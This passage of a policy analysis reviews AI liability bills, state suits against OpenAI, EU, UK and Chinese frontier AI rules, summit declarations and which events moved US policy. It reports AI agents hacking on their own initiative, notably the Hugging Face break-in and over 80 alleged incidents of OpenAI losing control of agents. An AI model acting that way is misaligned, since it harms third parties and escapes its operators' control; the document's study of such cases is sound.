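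A developer in California can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. *AB 316* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, warned that courts may struggle with unpredictable systems because traditional liability depends on foreseeability and blame. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) disputes part of this worry by challenging the common claim that AI's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation.

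Other state laws differ on who can enforce them. California's SB 243, also from 2025, lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot for at least $1,000 per violation if they are injured because the operator broke the law's safety rules. Only the state attorney general can enforce Texas's AI law of the same year, which gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised federal framework for managing AI risks.

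### To sue or to shield

The first federal bills of 2025 were just as divided. In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed their models' training and specifications. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to offer that exchange.

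In September, Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Matthew Raine, whose family was suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, also testified. Within two weeks, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let injured people and attorneys general bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. A summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for these claims.

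The bill would help victims most by making defects easier to prove. Outsiders can rarely identify the exact flaw in a model, but Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains that plaintiffs could use circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Treating AI as a product would also rule out a possible defence under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

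According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network of state legislators. That makes Hawley's co-sponsorship less surprising. The firm also notes that a plaintiff could win by showing that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't expressly define, so judges would have to decide what it means case by case.

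### The White House embraces liability

By the autumn of 2026, some of the strongest opponents of new AI rules were praising liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks agreed that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of control.

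Existing law has gaps, however. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when nobody told an AI agent to hack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable. Courts also have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it. LawAI recommends joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full sum from any responsible company, and the companies then split the cost among themselves.

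Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more confident about civil courts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Ohm telling a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is flexible enough for new situations. Ohm named state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as possible grounds for lawsuits, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

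Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a narrower remedy, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This is close to a negligence standard, but the penalties could include prison.

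Lori Trahan went further on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The SAFE AI Act draft of 2 December would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Users usually accept a company's terms of service, which may limit their right to sue, but a third party such as a hospital that has never dealt with the company has not accepted those terms. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the rule would cover an agent that hacks a hospital on its own initiative, but probably not a terrorist who deliberately uses a model to design a weapon, because that harm would be intended.

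The Future of Life Institute (2026) would also make developers liable when a terrorist uses their AI to cause catastrophic harm. Its model bill for states, published in July, imposes strict liability for such harm and gives help with a bioweapon as an example. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not emphasized liability. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline in November and mentioned civil penalties, which punish a company without compensating its victims, but not private lawsuits.

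| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Duty of reasonable care, with damages suits by the state | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Liability Directive, EU | Fault and causation easier to prove | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AB 316, California | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force |
| SB 243, California | Private suits over companion chatbots | In force |
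| RISE Act | Partial shield in return for disclosure | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability claims | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability to third parties even with reasonable care | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability to third parties for unintended actions | Draft |

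A law that regulates AI could also reduce liability. The September draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the senators negotiating it discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Depending on how broadly Congress worded it, the override could also have ended suits under state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims against its maker, and a licensing law for AI could have the same effect unless it explicitly preserves victims' right to sue.

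### The states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, a Republican, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases helped with suicide or violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built strong protections for young users.

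California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit is the closest thing yet to a test of liability for a frontier model that acts on its own. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal concept for interference with rights the whole community shares.

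Neither claim depends on a law about AI, so Trump's order against state AI laws is of little use against this suit, and California's legislature did not have to vote for the state to bring it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. It is not asking a court to decide who should compensate Hugging Face.

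The size of the fine depends on how the judge counts violations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each entity, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every misleading statement to every customer, the penalty could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court counted individual communications when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

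Court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, because a judge would in effect be setting safety rules for one company. Nuisance claims have a mixed record, though. California's courts accepted one against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His statement doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, though it may be true.

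### Insurance and safe harbours

Companies object that liability would make them pay for things they can't control. Meta and other opponents of SB 1047 argued that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take responsibility for what strangers do with them. At the September hearing, Republican senators Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida objected instead that America must not fall behind China.

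A bill can be written to address much of the complaint about control. Under another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills, a developer would no longer be treated as the manufacturer once a third party had altered its AI model substantially and unforeseeably. Each company's share of the damages would depend on its contribution to the harm.

Insurance can replace the uncertain cost of a lawsuit with a regular premium, and insurers can charge careless developers more. But insurers must be able to estimate the risk. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies.

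Catastrophes are the hardest case for liability, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $100 million, so even strict liability gives them a tenth of the right incentive. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap. The United States requires it of nuclear plant operators, who also share the cost of a large accident, up to a total set by law.

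A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it follows certain practices, so its value depends on which practices it requires. The RISE Act mainly requires disclosure, and a company can disclose a dangerous practice without ending it. Requiring developers to pass an outside audit to qualify would improve safety more. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) examines safe harbours, remedies for victims and no-fault compensation funds, and recommends combining them for AI agents.

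### Help or substitute?

The lawsuits probably made chatbot legislation more likely. Garcia and Raine became the best-known witnesses for new rules, and the AI LEAD Act was introduced within weeks of their Senate testimony. California's legislature had passed SB 243 before the hearing, but Garcia's case could still have influenced it, since it had been public for almost a year by then. News coverage of the deaths might have had the same effect without any lawsuits.

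The case is weaker for frontier models. California's suit can't have prompted the Hawley–Murphy bill or the CLAIM Act, because both came before it. The July break-in is a more likely cause of both bills and the suit. The possibility of lawsuits has given the White House a reason to oppose new rules, and it now treats liability as a substitute for legislation, but members of both parties in Congress are still drafting bills.

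The bills could benefit if a judge threw out California's nuisance claim. Bessent and Sacks would then find it harder to argue that existing law is enough, and Trahan would have a clear example of the gap the CLAIM Act is meant to fill. If California instead won strict orders against OpenAI, some legislators might decide that the courts had already dealt with the problem.

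## Did feasibility move the same way outside the United States?

The European Union, Britain and China faced the same AI models as the United States but have different institutions, so comparing the four helps separate causes specific to American politics from causes that operated everywhere. The EU enacted a law covering frontier models in 2024, then postponed parts of it that don't apply to those models. Britain's government also promised a law on frontier models in 2024 but has not introduced one.

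### How the EU passed its AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by how people use them, banning a few uses and putting strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. The elected European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, which must both approve such a law, added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

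EU governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success gave the European Parliament a reason to add specific duties for the models behind it to the AI Act in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes. France and Germany each had a promising AI developer to protect. The duties stayed binding but were made lighter, and Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

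The Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations to assess and reduce the most serious risks and to report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. The Commission can fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to €1.5 billion, while the three American state laws allow at most $1 million for a first violation.

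Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. In 2023 Europe had a ready proposal, a two-year-old bill to which supporters of frontier rules could add a chapter. In the United States, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had only a one-page framework.

### Postponing a law already passed

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties covering high-risk AI systems. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published the first standard in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

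Meanwhile, in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, also called for a delay to the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules generally. The Commission proposed a delay in November, less than five months after ruling one out.

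The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An online legal guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the regulation repealed nothing already in force. But the regulation did narrow the Act's reach by moving AI in machinery mainly under the EU's separate machinery law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

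The same regulation added two bans, so feasibility moved in both directions. One covers tools that make nude images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects this ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Agence Europe reported the 2026 votes. Its articles *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) cover the committee votes.

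| Vote in the European Parliament | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, full Parliament, March 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 | 85% |
| Omnibus, committees, 18 March 2026 | 101 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
| Omnibus, committees, 2 June 2026 | 93 | 4 | 15 | 83% |
| Omnibus, full Parliament, 16 June 2026 | 423 | 57 | 174 | 65% |

The delay passed with less support than the law it delayed, but the 231 members who abstained or voted no were not united in wanting to keep the original dates. In *AI Omnibus*, Szczepanski (2026) reports that the far-right Patriots for Europe group refused to support the compromise and that French liberals and socialists largely abstained. Groups so far apart politically probably had different objections.

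By June, members also had little time to choose an alternative. Without a new law, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August with no standards to explain them. The Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

In mid-2024 almost any forecaster would have given the high-risk duties a good chance of starting on time, because the Act had already passed every veto point. But a future starting date gives the law's opponents another chance, because they only have to show that companies and regulators aren't ready, rather than persuade anyone to repeal the law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only bought itself time.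 If most standards are still missing in late 2027, the case for a second delay will be as good as the case for the first.

The EU kept the original timetable for the frontier chapter. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The chapter covers few companies and mostly affects American ones, whereas the part of the law that the EU delayed affects thousands of European businesses. The chapter also depends less on standards, because most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. The code protects companies less than a standard would, because following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

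The incidents of mid-2026 did not visibly change Europe's direction. The break-in at Hugging Face came in July, after the final votes, and European Parliament Research's timetable still showed the postponed dates in late October. The Commission also resisted calls from members of Parliament for new liability rules. Normally only the Commission can propose a law, so its reluctance can stop a measure before anyone drafts it.

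### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Its first King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, made a similar commitment.

Lawyers expected a UK AI bill in March 2025. By that October, Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* (2025) gave the next King's Speech, possibly in May 2026, as the earliest date for it. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill* quotes the science minister, Lord Vallance, saying in the summer of 2025 that the government remained committed to legislation. But Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, found in October 2026 that the government had introduced no law on frontier developers. It had obtained powers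 to make AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

The bill failed because the government chose not to introduce it, not because a veto point blocked it. A British government with a large majority faces no filibuster or presidential veto, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't block manifesto promises. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) links the delay to caution about diverging from the Trump administration.

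Support in Parliament grew but did not change that choice. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that more than 100 MPs and peers backed a call, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and three days later ControlAI published a letter supporting it from more than 70 MPs and peers. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

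Seventy members is about one in twenty across the two houses. Sobel had introduced his bill through a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, and the government refused to give it. The letter is better evidence that a British politician can now back a ban without embarrassment than that Parliament might pass one.

Two committees also asked for legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Sobel chairs that committee, so its report and his bill are not wholly independent signs of support, although the committee's members come from several parties. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards,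 including the government's lack of a statutory right to examine models and of any power to halt a dangerous one.

Ministers gave different reasons for refusing. Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office in September, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer consulted for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without permission, but a developer with licensed data can train any model.

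Meanwhile, the government sought new powers over AI by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to investigate AI security incidents and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article opposed to the clause, says it would give ministers much broader powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill had not yet become law.

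Such powers would not fulfil the 2024 promise, because ministers could choose not to use them. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said the law should not require independent testing before release. He feared that American developers would withhold their best models from Britain in response, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal.

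The evidence on access gives Reynolds limited support. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of model releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Britain's rate was therefore more than half the EU's, even though Britain doesn't have the AI Act. If the Act caused the whole difference, it affected 4 releases in every 100. Its effect could be larger, though, because companies might be more willing to delay or withhold releases in Britain, where they would lose fewer customers.

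### China

China moved faster than the democracies. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies that offer chatbots to the public have to register them and pass a security assessment, which is close to licensing. The main purpose is to control chatbots' political content, so the rules are poor evidence that China would accept limits on frontier development for safety.

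Officials also weakened the draft before adopting it. The final rules exempt research and products that the public can't use, and they call for developers to improve the accuracy of training data instead of guaranteeing it, as the draft required. China's cabinet listed a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Leaders who don't face competitive elections can act within months on a measure they want, but their wish to win the AI race limits which measures they support.

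### What governments would sign

International declarations are easier to adopt than laws because they bind nobody, so governments' refusals to sign them are revealing.

| Meeting | Governments that signed | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | That frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
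| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or Britain | Principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US, China and Britain | Voluntary cooperation, mainly to spread AI's benefits |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

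The Seoul summit came closest to specific safety measures. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety plans and to define risks so severe that they would not release a model. Nine months later, US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain complained that the text had too little on security. A list of signatories would not show that the two countries gave nearly opposite justifications.

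Between the Bletchley and Delhi summits, the number of signatories almost tripled, while catastrophic risk went from the main subject to a minor one. Measuring support for AI safety by the number of signatories would therefore show an increase when support was falling.

The Paris Call returned to the subject of safety, but with far fewer governments. Ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

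Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue it. The deadline is also short, given that negotiators spent about two years on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which largely exempts national security. For the United States to join a binding treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent, which is harder to get than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A non-binding declaration could be ready in time. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to promote a global code on AI.

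### American causes and common ones

Britain and the United States had both turned away from rules for frontier AI by 2025, even though American voters had chosen a president who opposed regulation and British voters had chosen a party that promised it. Elections therefore can't explain the shared shift. Fear of falling behind is a better candidate, since it appears in Cruz's questions to Altman, the Commission's delay and Reynolds's worry about access.

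But these cases are not independent. If British ministers held back to avoid a quarrel with Trump, the failures in London and Washington had the same American cause and are not two separate pieces of evidence for a worldwide mood. Part of the European delay may also have had an American cause, although European companies and missing standards would probably have been enough to produce the delay.

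The comparison weakens the idea that removing America's veto points would be enough to pass AI safety measures. Britain has far fewer veto points and tight limits on campaign spending, yet it passed no such measures. The EU passed a law even though Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments had to agree. The filibuster or the veto can still stop a particular bill in Washington, but a government also has to want the measure, and it helps to have a draft well advanced when the issue gains attention.

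If no country can act alone, as Reynolds argues, an American law would make a British one easier to pass, because developers could hardly avoid rules in their home market by leaving Britain. Suppose Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing a licensing law by 2029, and Britain has a 60 percent chance of passing one if Congress does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Britain's overall chance is then also 20 percent. A forecaster who treated the two laws as independent would put the chance of both passing at 4 percent instead of the correct 12 percent.

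## Which events changed what was possible, and how fast?

In 2026 two changes in American AI policy followed soon after alarming news. Trump signed an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking abilities. The White House reached an agreement with six companies three weeks after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Whether the news caused the policies is harder to establish than the dates suggest.

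### How political scientists explain sudden change

The idea of a policy window comes from Kingdon (1984), whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government, mostly about health and transport. Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely independently of one another. Experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power wants it. Then a crisis or an election opens a window, and somebody has to attach the proposal to the new problem before officials lose interest or leave office. Some windows open on schedule, as when a new president takes office, but crises come without warning, so people who start drafting only after one begins are often too late.

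*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, uncommon event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. How much policy changed depended heavily on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after earthquakes, but no comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes.

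Of the events that people credit with changing AI policy, only the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face clearly fits this definition. Mythos had harmed nobody when Anthropic announced it, though it showed that greater harm was possible. ChatGPT was a popular product, and a resignation is only a report of danger.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1993) studied policy over decades and found that it changed little for long periods, with rare, large changes in between. Officials can pay attention to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most policies to specialists, who make small adjustments. When a subject attracts wider attention, new committees and interest groups get involved, and each change makes the next one easier. American policy on nuclear power shifted this way from enthusiasm in the 1950s to hostility in the 1970s. Baumgartner, Jones and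 colleagues later found the same pattern in government budgets, where most annual changes are tiny but huge ones are far more common than a bell curve would predict.

If AI policy behaves like this, its average pace over the past few years is a poor guide to the next year. Three years without a federal law don't show that a law is far off. But under this pattern, most years bring no jump, and a jump can go in either direction.

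### What a good estimate looks like

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) shows how to estimate the effect of an event. It compares states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. If the number of gun bills rises more in the states that had a shooting, the shooting is a likely cause, because national trends affect both groups and nobody can predict which state will have a shooting in a given year.

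The data Poliquin describes cover all 50 states from 1990 to 2014, with more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. A mass shooting led to about 15 percent more firearm bills in the state over the following year. After a shooting, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled under Republican legislatures, while the study found no clear effect on enacted laws under Democratic ones. Someone who counted only bills would have missed this difference and concluded that shootings lead to gun control.

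News about AI can also push policy in either direction. People who fear AI see a startling new model as a reason to slow down, while people who fear that China will build the technology first see it as a reason to speed up.

Researchers can't easily repeat the gun study for frontier AI, because everyone in the country learned of ChatGPT and Mythos at about the same time, so there are no unaffected states to compare. The method would work better for data centres, because companies build them in some places and not others.

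### Six candidate events

The table lists what changed within 90 days of each event. The least familiar event is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best and was free to download. A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

| Event | Polls | Bills | Executive acts | Politicians' positions |
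|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | Pew's 14-point jump in concern appears only in its next survey, that summer | None on licensing | White House meeting with company heads in May 2023 | Senators discuss licensing at a May hearing |
| Trump's election (5 November 2024) | No clear change | None on frontier safety | Trump revokes Biden's AI order on 20 January | The new president opposes safety rules |
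| DeepSeek R1 (20 January 2025) | YouGov: 34% expected AI to harm society in December, 40% in March | Bills to cut AI ties with China and keep DeepSeek off government devices | Texas and other states bar DeepSeek from state devices | Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Annenberg: "too little" regulation went from 65% to 68%, within the margin of error | Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June | June order, then export controls on Anthropic | Some of Trump's advisers favour government review |
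| Hugging Face break-in (July 2026) | No repeated poll | FRONTIER Act, superintelligence ban | Review framework in August, accord in September | Sanders and Casar call for a ban |
| Resignation and warnings by AI researchers (September 2026) | No repeated poll | CLAIM Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | September accord, with dates set in December | Some Republicans favour slowing down, while Trump calls the danger a "hoax" |

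Several of these changes were probably caused by a different event from the one listed beside them. DeepSeek published R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, so nobody can separate the effects of those two events on the months that followed. The FRONTIER Act came out in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, but its sponsors had published a draft in June.

The break-in probably had little influence on the August framework either. Trump's June order gave officials 60 days to design it, so it was due on 1 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August. The September accord falls within 90 days of both the break-in and the researchers' warnings.

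A 90-day window is also long enough to include a policy step by chance. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration took at least six notable steps on AI, never much more than three months apart, so a window starting on almost any date would have contained one. The direction of each step is therefore better evidence than its timing. The steps in December 2025 and March 2026 aimed to stop states from regulating AI, while those from June on increased the government's own scrutiny of frontier models.

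The list also leaves out events that were not followed by new safety measures. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing most of the work. This was an actual attack, whereas Mythos represented a potential one. Four weeks later, Trump signed the order against state AI laws.

The six cases overlap and were chosen partly because something followed them, so they can't settle what caused these changes. Looking closely at what officials said and had already drafted can still rule out some explanations.

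### Mythos and the June order

On 7 April 2026, in the week Anthropic announced Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of leading banks in Washington to warn them about it. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that many of them were already in town for another meeting, which helps explain how quickly this one came together.

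The Washington Examiner reported that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI had agreed by 5 May to show the government new models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, said future models should come out only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell, so Hassett was describing licensing. In a month, a member of the Trump administration had gone from opposing AI rules to suggesting the strictest kind.

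Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked Hassett, and on 21 May Trump called off the signing of a much weaker order while company executives were travelling to the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls to Trump from David Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks had indicated earlier that week he wouldn't oppose the order, but then reportedly told Trump that voluntary reviews would work like licensing and that a later president could make them compulsory.

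Trump signed a version of the AI executive order on 2 June, without a ceremony. It would give the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Officials' stated reasons support the view that Mythos mattered. Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", according to the Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity threat to your bank account*. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention Mythos, only "new national security considerations", but it applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities. If officials had become more concerned about AI safety in general, the order would probably also have covered biological weapons or loss of control.

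Other evidence suggests that Mythos sped up work that officials had already begun. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter on a related plan for the Pentagon to test AI for government use. One of them said that officials had been working on the plan before Mythos. Many of the ideas under discussion had also already appeared in Biden's order.

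Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that bank leaders had already been warning for years about the systems they use to send one another money, and had been developing backups with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. One of those systems, Fedwire, moved more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. New models like Mythos increased the pressure, and Bessent then steered the administration away from its hands-off approach. This is close to what Birkland found after earthquakes, with the banks as the organised group that had already been seeking attention for the problem. If the hacking campaign of November 2025 didn't alarm the banks in the same way, that may explain why it had so little effect.

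The administration may also have had a more tactical motive. It wanted Congress to pass its framework overriding state AI laws, and it needed support from some Democrats to do so. *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (The Daily Signal, 2026) cites an AI industry source who said Democrats had grown more interested in negotiating since the first news of a possible order. This claim comes from one anonymous source in an industry with an interest in the outcome, so it deserves less weight than Bessent's public statements or the text of the order.

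Most plausibly, Mythos determined when the order came and which danger it addressed, while the order's methods came from earlier plans. Public opinion seems to have played little part, since demand for regulation hardly changed in Annenberg's polls.

### The September warnings and the accord

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a social media post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the resignation to Monday 7 September, while *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) gives Tuesday. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

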